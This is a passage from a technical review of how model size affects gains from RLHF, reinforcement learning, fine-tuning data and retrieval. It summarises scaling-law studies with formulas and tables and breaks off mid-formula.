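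Models of similar size can respond differently to the same fine-tuning data, and a poor match between model and data can do harm. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B on maths solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model. Gemma got worse on all the tests outside maths, while Qwen improved on some of them. The researchers attribute the difference to how closely each model resembled the one that wrote the solutions.

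In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that larger models gained less from RLHF. They tuned GLM models with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, using the same reward model to grade answers at every size. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the smallest model to 1.9 for the largest. The gain also fell with model size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters.

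A ceiling effect probably does not explain this decline. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 32 percent on the three tests before tuning. The largest model's 1.9-point gain would be equally large in log-odds only if that model had started at about 88 percent, which is unlikely on tests this hard.

Hou and colleagues suspect errors in the reward model. A stronger model has less to learn from a reward model of fixed quality, and the reward model's mistakes matter more when the answers are already good. With four answers sampled per prompt, the 9-billion-parameter model's average gain on five tests rose from 1.6 points with a reward model of its own size to 2.8 points with a 32-billion-parameter one.

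One study concluded that preference tuning makes less effective use of extra compute than pretraining does. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of one helped, but further samples added little. Test scores levelled off early in training, even though the reward model's ratings kept rising. These results apply to training with a learned reward model, which graded the maths and programming answers as well as general conversation.

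The gain can grow with model size when the feedback also improves with size. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on comparisons between pairs of answers to tasks without a checkable solution. The tuned model won 54.6 percent of comparisons with its starting version at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2 percent at 14 billion, where 50 percent would mean no improvement. The paper's explanation is that the advantage of judging answers over writing them grows with model size.

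*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also uses models to filter out errors during training. Accuracy with one attempt improved at every size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With several attempts, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained more than the two smaller ones, which improved on two tests and declined slightly on two others.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to select training prompts that clearly outperformed a baseline recipe on a large model. This result is compatible with Hou and colleagues' findings, because a better recipe can keep outperforming a worse one even if both produce smaller gains on larger models.

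### A power law for reinforcement learning

When a program can check the answers, the quality of the grader no longer varies with the size of the model. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used this kind of training on seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained both the pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned ones on about 50,000 maths problems, and tested them on 500 others. Their results fit two equations:

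log *L*(*N*, *X*) = −*k*(*N*) · log *X* + *E*(*N*)

*k*(*N*) = *K*max / (1 + *N*₀/*N*)

- *L* is the share of test problems the model gets wrong.
- *N* is the number of parameters.
- *X* is the amount of reinforcement learning, measured either in compute or in training problems.
- *k*(*N*) is the learning efficiency, which determines how quickly errors fall as *X* grows.
- *E*(*N*) sets the overall level of errors for a model of that size.
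- *K*max is the limit that learning efficiency approaches as models grow.
- *N*₀ is the model size at which learning efficiency reaches half that limit.

For the pretrained models, a fit based on compute gives *K*max = 0.152 and *N*₀ = 17.4 billion. At 7 billion parameters, *k* is therefore 0.152 / (1 + 17.4/7), or 0.044, and ten times as much training compute multiplies the error rate by 10^−0.044, or about 0.90. At 72 billion parameters, *k* is 0.122, and the same increase multiplies the error rate by 0.75. If both models started with an error rate of 60 percent, the increase would reduce it to 54 percent for the smaller model and 45 percent for the larger one.

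The table shows this efficiency alongside the other two quantities. Tan and colleagues estimated the maximum gain by fitting an alternative S-shaped formula to the first 30 percent of each training run.

| Parameters | Final score | Estimated maximum gain in points | Errors removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 18.2% | 7.3 | 5% |
| 7 billion | 33.8% | 18.8 | 10% |
| 14 billion | 45.0% | 25.2 | 14% |
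| 32 billion | 54.0% | 32.8 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 60.7% | 30.8 | 25% |

Final score, efficiency and gain over the starting point all rise with model size up to 32 billion parameters. The largest model has the highest final score and efficiency, but its gain is 2 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter model's. This difference may not be real, because it is small for an extrapolation from early training. Still, there is no sign that the gain keeps growing beyond 32 billion parameters.

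The larger model's efficiency advantage also depends on the scale used to measure scores. Because *k* measures the share of errors removed, the same gain in points produces a higher *k* in a model with fewer errors left. If the fitted slopes held all the way to the final scores, the last tenfold increase in compute raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 13.9 to 18.2 percent and the 72-billion-parameter model's from 47.9 to 60.7 percent. The larger model removed five times the share of errors and gained three times as many points, but its gain in log-odds was only 1.6 times as large.

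Tan and colleagues fitted the law to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model. The prediction closely matched the actual training curve. Because the law has no formula for how *E* changes with size, the test covered how fast the model would improve but not what score it would reach. In a separate test, the early part of a training run predicted the rest well.

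The limit is less certain than the slowdown, because only one Qwen model in the study had more than 32 billion parameters. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the fits imply that ten times the compute can remove at most 26 to 28 percent of errors, however large the model. For Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the same equations fit well, but the limit is lower, at 16 to 19 percent.

Larger models always made fewer errors after training on the same number of problems. But at equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one, because each of its training steps used less compute and so it had completed more of them.

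The improvements were mostly in maths. Programming and science scores barely changed at any size, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles, especially those with 14 billion parameters. Limited capacity probably did not cause this decline, since it should affect the smallest models most.

### How high reinforcement learning can go

Under Tan and colleagues' main law, enough training would eventually eliminate nearly all errors. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a curve with a ceiling instead:

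*R* − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the share of correct answers after training with compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share before training. *A* is the ceiling on the final score, so *A* − *R*₀ is the largest possible gain. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half that gain, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises. The formula therefore distinguishes between final score, gain and speed of learning.

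In one study, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 hours of chip time, and a curve fitted to results from the first half of training closely predicted results from the second half. A larger model, which uses 17 billion of its parameters at a time, had a higher performance ceiling. These results cannot establish how the ceiling changes with size, because they cover only two models and the models differ in design.

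The recipe can also change the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. A comparison of model sizes could therefore come out differently under another recipe, especially if a recipe's flaws hurt some sizes more than others. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that perform better early in training fall behind later, so rankings of recipes based on short runs can be wrong.

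Results also depend on the model family. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B with the same reinforcement learning on maths problems, and their scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside maths. How well early training predicted later scores also varied with the training data and the test.

### The effect of pretraining on later gains

Models of different sizes often differ in the amount or kind of their pretraining, which can distort comparisons. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *EvoLM* by training more than 100 models from scratch. The table shows maths scores for models with 1 and 4 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. All of these models had first been trained on 50 billion additional tokens, mostly from maths texts, and on 100,000 worked answers.

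| Parameters and initial pretraining | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 80 billion tokens | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 | 0.47 |
| 4 billion, 80 billion tokens | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 | 0.38 |
| 1 billion, 160 billion tokens | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 | 0.37 |
| 4 billion, 160 billion tokens | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion, 320 billion tokens | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 | 0.43 |

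After 80 billion tokens of pretraining, the smaller model scored higher and gained more from reinforcement learning. After 160 billion, the larger model led by 9.2 points before reinforcement learning and 10.3 points after, so it gained slightly more in points, though slightly less in log-odds. With a majority vote among 16 answers, the two models gained 8.3 and 8.4 points.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens took about as much compute to pretrain as a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion tokens. Yet the smaller model scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, and gained 1.6 points more from it. At these sizes, the amount of pretraining data mattered at least as much as the number of parameters.

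Qi and colleagues also varied the earlier stages of training for the 1-billion-parameter model. Training on more maths text before fine-tuning increased the gain from reinforcement learning, so these two stages complemented each other. More passes through the worked answers during fine-tuning reduced that gain, which suggests that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning overlap.

### Evidence from game-playing agents

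Studies of reinforcement learning outside language models give another reason not to assume a smooth trend. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They measured model size by the compute used per game frame. In both games, the best model size grew by a factor of about 2.7 for every tenfold increase in training compute. Scaling laws fitted to smaller experiments predicted good model sizes for runs with ten times as much compute.

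Average game scores extrapolated poorly, while Elo ratings, based on how often one agent outscored another, extrapolated much better. In the largest runs, with 100 times the compute of the experiments used for fitting, predicted Elo ratings were about 80 points too high in both games.

In the game Craftax, the larger of two networks performed better at 10^14 training operations, worse at 3 × 10^14 and better again at 10^15. Agents first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon for a greater reward. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this switch required little extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. They argue that reinforcement learning may have no single scaling law for all environments. Their agents had no pretraining, so the exact growth rates do not carry over to language models.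 However, a study that compares two language model sizes at only one level of compute could miss a similar reversal.

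## How much fine-tuning data models of different sizes need

Fine-tuning examples are expensive because people have to write them or a stronger model has to generate them. Larger models usually need fewer examples to reach a given score. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports the same pattern in pretraining, where large models match the performance of small ones after training on less text. This pattern also fits the finding that errors fall faster in larger models during reinforcement learning on maths.

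### What pretraining is worth in fine-tuning data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained Transformers of many sizes on Python code, either from scratch or after pretraining on English text. They then calculated how much extra Python a from-scratch model of the same size would need to match each pretrained model's loss. When fine-tuning data is scarce, this amount follows a power law:

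*D*T = *k* · *D*F^*α* · *N*^*β*

- *D*T is the effective data transferred, meaning the extra Python that pretraining is worth, in characters.
- *D*F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions.
- *α* determines how quickly *D*T grows with the fine-tuning data. It is smaller when the pretraining data is closer to the target.
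- *β* determines how quickly *D*T grows with model size.
- *k* sets the overall level.

For transfer from English to Python, *k* is 19,000, *α* is 0.18 and *β* is 0.38. A tenfold larger model therefore gets 10^0.38, or 2.4, times as much effective data from pretraining, while ten times as much fine-tuning data raises *D*T only 1.5-fold. To match a tenfold increase in model size, a developer would need about 130 times as much Python data, which Hernandez and colleagues round to 100. The larger model also reaches a lower loss from the same amount of effective data, an advantage the formula leaves out.

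The law is approximate. For one model with 40 million parameters, trained on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was worth about 1,000 times that much data, while the formula gives about 470 times.

How much fine-tuning data a larger model can replace also depends on the pretraining data. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, *β* stayed at 0.38, but *k* rose to 210,000 and *α* fell to 0.096. Pretraining therefore helped more when there was little Python to fine-tune on, and adding more Python increased that benefit even less. By the formula, making the model ten times larger would increase the benefit as much as using about 9,000 times as much fine-tuning data, which is far outside the range the experiments covered.

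### Where the transfer law stops applying

Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python each model would need to get within 1 percent of the loss that unlimited Python would give. Their law holds only up to about a tenth of that amount. With very large datasets, pretraining can do harm. When trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, models with 1 million parameters did better from scratch than when pretrained on English first. They call this "ossification", the idea being that pretraining leaves the weights in a state from which a small model cannot easily recover. They did not try to fix it by adjusting the training settings, and they thought large models might behave differently.

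The experiments covered only Python and only fine-tuning in which the model predicts more text. It is unknown whether the same law describes reinforcement learning or training on worked answers. A later paper, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), models the loss directly from pretraining steps and the amount of fine-tuning data, but leaves out model size.

### A larger model or more examples

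Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied tasks closer to ordinary use. They pretrained bilingual models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them for translation and for summarising news in several languages, with up to 20 million examples. Their law multiplies the effects of model size *N* and fine-tuning data *D*:

*L* = *A* / (*N*^*a* · *D*^*b*) + *E*

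*L* is the loss after fine-tuning, and *E* is the part of it that neither a larger model nor more data can remove. The rest is reducible loss. *A*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each task and method. The table converts the published exponents into the effect of a larger model or more data. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

| Task and method | Reducible loss removed by doubling the model | Reducible loss removed by ten times the data | Increase in data that equals doubling the model |
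|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, all weights | 30% | 29% | 11-fold |
| English–Chinese, all weights | 21% | 28% | 5-fold |
| Summarising, all weights | 15% | 18% | 7-fold |
| English–German, LoRA | 22% | 17% | 22-fold |
| English–Chinese, LoRA | 19% | 6% | over 5,000-fold |
| Summarising, LoRA | 7% | 7% | 13-fold |

A developer who trains all the weights would need 5 to 11 times as many examples to match a model twice the size. The figure for LoRA on English–Chinese is extreme only because extra examples hardly helped there. The fitted law also predicted the 16-billion-parameter model's results poorly on that task, probably because that model's pretraining had been unstable, so this figure is one of the least reliable.

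If the effects of model size and fine-tuning data multiply, extra data removes the same share of the reducible loss at every model size, so it removes a smaller amount from a larger model. If they add, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every size. The evidence that they multiply is thin. The multiplicative law predicted held-out results better than an additive one on both translation tasks, with average errors of 0.0048 against 0.0079 for German and 0.018 against 0.022 for Chinese, but the additive law was slightly better on summarising.

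### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Large models may need few fine-tuning examples because they have little left to learn from them. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that further training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. People judged its replies at least as good as GPT-4's on 43 percent of 300 prompts, and tended to prefer them to replies from the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

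Other results in *LIMA* fit the hypothesis. Adding only 30 sample conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer dialogues from 45 to 76 percent. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many examples from one website did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its replies. *LIMA* provides little evidence about the effect of model size. Zhou and colleagues could tune the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, but training was more stable with at least 2,000.

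A prompt can sometimes replace fine-tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites URIAL, a prompt by Lin and colleagues that explains the task and gives a few examples. It gets a pretrained model to follow instructions without changing its weights. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews comparisons of the words that base and chat models choose, and concludes that much of the difference is in a small set of stylistic words. It also argues that reasoning may be less superficial than these differences in style.

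Two papers extended the hypothesis to reasoning. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 maths problems with detailed solutions. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 problems, mostly in maths and science. The table shows how models with 32 billion parameters scored on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 |
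|---|---|---|
| **Reported by Ye and colleagues** | | |
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 0 | 16.5% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% |
| **Reported by Muennighoff and colleagues** | | |
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 0 | 26.7% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Bespoke | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 800,000 | 72.6% |

The untrained model's two scores differ by 10 points, or three problems, so the halves of the table are not directly comparable. In the upper half, training on LIMO's 817 examples gave a higher score than training on either of two sets more than 100 times as large. In the lower half, both of the larger sets gave higher scores than s1, and the best model trained on 800 times as many examples. Its training solutions came from a different teacher, so better solutions may explain part of its lead. Muennighoff and colleagues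 gained little by training on their whole pool of 59,000 examples instead of the 1,000 they selected for s1.

Only 54 percent of s1's training solutions were correct, so the model probably learned a way of working through problems more than any particular mathematics, which favours the hypothesis. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a 1-billion-parameter model, which learned the form of an answer from a minimal set of examples and then improved its reasoning through reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that larger models would need even fewer examples, but this is untested.

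These small datasets took a lot of work to make. Ye and colleagues picked their 817 problems from tens of millions and took some solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Muennighoff and colleagues found that choosing 1,000 examples by cruder methods lowered AIME scores by about 30 points. Both projects also started from a model that had already been post-trained.

Parameter count did not determine how well a model performed after training on so few examples. Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B on the LIMO data, and it scored only 10.0 percent on AIME. Qwen2.5, which has the same size and design but was pretrained on better maths and code data, had scored 16.5 percent before any training on the LIMO data.

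### Reasoning that keeps improving

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue that the hypothesis accurately describes how fine-tuning affects the format of a model's answers, but not how it affects the model's ability. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on maths, programming, instruction following and questions that require several facts. Llama 3 8B had mostly learned the required format after 100 examples, but it made fewer reasoning errors after 1,000, and fewer still after training on the full sets of thousands of examples.

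Part of the disagreement comes from how the two sides measure success. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test, and the maths-trained model solved 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o judged the LIMA-trained model's reply better 84 percent of the time. Preference ratings like those in *LIMA* can therefore miss a large difference in ability.

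Fine-tuning also taught models to use facts that were not in their pretraining data. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3's training data ended. Each question required one further step of reasoning.

| Llama 3 8B | Without the news event | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 12% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned on older multi-step questions | 27% | 71% |

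The joint gain is 59 points, which is more than the sum of the separate gains (15 and 22) and more than adding log-odds would predict, so fine-tuning and supplied facts complement each other here. Fine-tuning taught the model to recall a relevant event and then reason from it. In the farming experiment with GPT-4, fine-tuning taught some of the same facts that retrieval supplied, and the two overlapped under the stricter grading.

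### Measuring how much information tuning adds

Words such as "knowledge" and "format" are too vague to settle the dispute, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced them with task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use the model's weights. The hypothesis then becomes that a pretrained model makes this program short for many hard tasks.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so they built many and kept the best for each length. Some contained a compressed prompt, others compressed training examples and instructions for training on them, and others the weights of a small add-on such as LoRA. Prompts did best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and added weights among the longest.

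| Pretrained model | Test | Score reached | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 72.2% | 545 bytes |
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 78.4% | 151 kilobytes |
| Olmo3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6% (its best) | about 0.6 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% (its best) | about 6.2 gigabytes |

On GSM8K, smaller models needed more information and still scored lower. SmolLM3's best program is about as large as the model itself. But on the instruction-following test IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly over 1.25 megabytes. The GSM8K trend is only suggestive because it comes from three models in two families.

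Both sides can be right by this measure. A few hundred bytes can give a large model most of the gain, as Zhou and colleagues would expect, while the last few points may need far more, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural cut-off between superficial and deep. The measure also doesn't count the work of finding a good program, which for LIMO meant searching through millions of problems.

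Full post-training still achieved more than any of these programs, raising SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. After that, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training therefore seems to do more than draw out abilities the model already had, although a better program might exist that nobody has found. The post-training data also included GSM8K's training problems.

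Counting trained parameters is a less reliable test. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) counted as superficial only what a model can do after training its output layer alone, and found that this is not enough for maths. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that other methods reach higher scores with less information. Even at one bit per parameter, SmolLM3 would need 3 billion bits, 100 times the size of the GSM8K dataset they used. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between methods that train few parameters and full fine-tuning narrows considerably in larger models.

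### Models that become harder to fine-tune

More pretraining usually makes a model easier to improve, but too much can make it harder. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 percent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. On several other tests, it scored only as well as a version with half as much pretraining.

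Springer and colleagues attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues. They trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighs the added damage, but eventually the damage grows faster. Gentler fine-tuning delays that point but also limits what the model can learn.

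The problem did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be more robust, or these may have had too little pretraining for their size. OLMo-1B began to suffer at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the larger models had only about 430. If the problem depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach the same point at about 17 trillion tokens. This is compatible with earlier findings that more pretraining helps, because Zhang and colleagues stopped at 283 billion tokens, and the 1-billion-parameter models that gained from longer pretraining in EvoLM stopped at 320 billion.

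### Reaching a score sooner and gaining more

A model that needs fewer examples to reach a given score does not necessarily gain more from them. If a large model scores 60 percent before fine-tuning and a small one scores 30, the large model needs no examples at all to reach 60, even if fine-tuning would do nothing for it. Comparing gains requires each model's scores with different amounts of data. The power laws that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted provide these:

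| Family and task | Smaller model, 100 → 1,000 examples | 70-billion-parameter model, 100 → 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), maths | 34.2 → 47.0 (+12.8) | 53.3 → 68.7 (+15.4) |
| Llama 3 (8B), multi-step questions | 21.1 → 29.4 (+8.3) | 40.9 → 53.8 (+12.9) |
| Llama 3 (8B), instructions | 46.9 → 55.6 (+8.7) | 55.9 → 67.9 (+12.0) |
| Llama 2 (7B), maths | 10.5 → 15.2 (+4.7) | 43.6 → 60.9 (+17.3) |

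In every row, the large model does better with 100 examples than the small one does with 1,000, mostly because it was already better before fine-tuning. But the large model also gains more from the next 900 examples, in log-odds as well as in points. Models learn the format from the first 100, so this extra gain is probably in ability. The curves are based on few training runs at the largest size, and they can't be used to measure the gain over an untuned model, because a power law gives a score of zero for zero examples.

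In Zhang and colleagues' law for translation, by contrast, ten times the data removes 29 percent of the reducible loss at any model size when all the weights are trained for English–German. A model ten times larger has only 30 percent as much reducible loss, so its absolute gain is less than a third as large. Across the three tasks, ten times the fine-tuning data lowers the loss as much as using a model 1.9 to 2.6 times larger. That multiple depends on the task but is the same whether the starting model has 1 billion parameters or 16 billion.

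## Whether retrieval helps less as models memorize more

Fine-tuning puts new information into a model's weights, while retrieval keeps it in documents and supplies relevant passages when the model is asked a question. Larger models retain more facts in their weights from pretraining, which could make retrieval less helpful to them. Whether it does depends on how common the facts are and how much searching a question takes.

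### How retrieved text reaches the model

Most systems add retrieved text to the prompt without changing the main model. A program cuts a collection of documents, called a datastore, into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then turns the question into a similar list, finds the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and pastes them in front of the question.

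RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) describe in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, builds retrieval into the network instead. It splits the input into chunks of 64 tokens and looks up similar passages for each chunk. A small separate network encodes these passages, and extra components in every third layer let the model use them as it predicts the next chunk. Developers can also add these components to a trained model and train only the new weights.

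RETRO gave early evidence that the gain from retrieval need not shrink as models grow. With models from about 150 million to 7 billion parameters, retrieval improved text prediction by a roughly constant amount, comparable to making the model ten times larger. Some of this improvement came from test passages that overlapped with the datastore, but retrieval also helped at every size on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the researchers collected their data. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the largest model scored 45.5 percent after fine-tuning with retrieval, against 30.4 percent for a similar model without it. None of these models was large enough to show what happens when a model can answer most questions from memory.

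### A formula for the gain

Suppose a model can already answer a share *m* of questions. Retrieval rescues a share *r* of the rest and spoils a share *d* of the answers the model would have got right. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *m*)*r* − *md*

This formula is the same as the one for self-correction, but repair and damage have different causes. If *r* is 60 percent and *d* is 5 percent, retrieval adds 40.5 points when *m* is 30 percent but only 8 points when *m* is 80 percent. When *m* is above about 92 percent, retrieval does more harm than good.

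The calculation assumes that *r* and *d* stay the same as models improve, but a stronger model may find the answer in a passage more often and ignore irrelevant passages more often. Suppose a weak model has an *m* of 30 percent, an *r* of 30 percent and a *d* of 10 percent, while a stronger one has 50, 60 and 5 percent. Retrieval adds 18 points to the weak model and 27.5 to the stronger one, even though the stronger one has fewer wrong answers to correct. The gain can't keep growing indefinitely as models improve, because it can never exceed the share of questions the model would get wrong without retrieval.

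### Common and rare facts

The share *m* varies greatly with how often a fact appears in the training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered about 25 percent of the questions that had around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent of those that had around 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model with and without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many.

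*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested ten models on PopQA, 14,000 questions about people, places and works of widely varying popularity. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored about 15 percent and GPT-3 only 19 percent. A 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat GPT-3 on these questions. On the most popular subjects, retrieval sometimes lowered GPT-3's score.

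In their results, GPT-3 answered 34 percent of all the questions correctly without retrieval. For every 100 questions, adding one retrieved Wikipedia passage corrected 17 wrong answers and made 10 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 7 points, so *r* was about 26 percent and *d* about 29 percent. The passage contained the right answer for 88 percent of the questions that became correct but only 14 percent of those that became wrong. Much of the loss therefore came from poor search results, and a better search program could have raised *r* and lowered *d* without any change to GPT-3.

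An average over all questions can hide opposite effects. With an *r* of 60 percent and a *d* of 5 percent, retrieval raises accuracy on rare facts by 53.5 points if the model can recall 10 percent of them, and lowers accuracy on common facts by about 2 points if it can recall 95 percent. Mallen and colleagues used this difference by retrieving passages only for subjects below a popularity threshold, which raised the best score on PopQA by 5.3 points to 46.5 percent. Their system still retrieved passages for almost every question with small models, but for 40 percent of questions with GPT-3 and one of the search programs.

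The two studies disagree about how much scale helps with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues saw little improvement. Kandpal and colleagues found steady improvement, but so slow that BLOOM would need at least a quadrillion parameters to match strong systems or people on questions with few relevant training documents. That extrapolation is based on models now several generations old, and better training data could change the rate of improvement. But models still fail on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent facts, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026).

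### Whether larger models use documents better

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) measured all three quantities at several model sizes. The table shows results for three Qwen2.5 models under two conditions: with ordinary search, and with a passage chosen because it contains the answer.

| Parameters | *m* | *r*, ordinary search | *d*, ordinary search | Net change in points | *r*, answer supplied | *d*, answer supplied | Net change in points |
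|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.0% | 4.6% | 64.0% | −1.6 | 10.0% | 57.0% | +4.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.6% | 6.2% | 53.6% | −1.9 | 12.8% | 45.6% | +4.9 |
| 7 billion | 18.5% | 8.0% | 51.2% | −2.9 | 14.6% | 41.6% | +4.2 |

Retrieval corrected a larger share of wrong answers in larger models and spoiled a smaller share of right ones, as the formula's critics would expect, but larger models also had more right answers to spoil. As model size increased, the net loss from ordinary search grew slightly, and the gain from supplying the answer hardly changed.

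The absolute scores are suspiciously low for models whose prompts contained the answer. Pandey compressed the weights to 4 bits and accepted only exact matches, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence counted as wrong. The datastore for ordinary search covered only about 2 percent of Wikipedia. The direction of the trends is more credible than the conclusion that retrieval harms small models in general.

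*Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found much higher rescue rates with a datastore of 22 million web pages. For five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, *r* was between 16 and 21 percent on Natural Questions and depended little on model size. Enlarging the datastore twelvefold raised the smallest model's score from 16.7 to 25.1 percent and the largest model's from 32.5 to 37.7 percent. The smallest model gained more than the largest in percentage points, share of errors removed and log-odds. The formula predicts this when a bigger datastore raises *r* by a similar amount for every model and the larger models have fewer unanswered questions.

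Harder questions can reverse this pattern because the model must also apply the passage it retrieves. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He et al., 2024) tested several model families with a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens. Retrieval raised Llama 2 7B from 64.1 to 77.0 percent on the trivia test TriviaQA, but only from 45.8 to 49.3 percent on MMLU, where many questions require reasoning. Pythia models, which had relatively little pretraining, gained about as much on trivia as the better-trained OLMo models. On MMLU, OLMo improved with retrieval, while Pythia stayed near random guessing even at 12 billion parameters. A weak model can copy a name from a passage but may be unable to apply a passage about inflation to an economics problem.

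Larger models may also be able to use more retrieved text. RETRO's smallest model improved with up to 10 retrieved passages per chunk, and its largest with up to 40.

### Varying pretraining and retrieval together

The clearest evidence comes from researchers who train their own models and so control the pretraining. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and gave them datastores of up to 20 billion tokens. They fitted this law:

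*L* = *P*(*N*, *D*) − *C* · *N*^−*δ* · (*D*/*N*)^−*ζ* · log(1 + *ηR*)

- *L* is the model's error and *P* is its error without retrieval.
- *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of pretraining tokens and *R* the number of tokens in the datastore.
- *δ* determines how the gain changes with model size. It is positive if smaller models gain more.
- *ζ* determines how the gain changes with pretraining per parameter. It is positive if models with less pretraining gain more.
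- *C* and *η* are constants fitted to each test.

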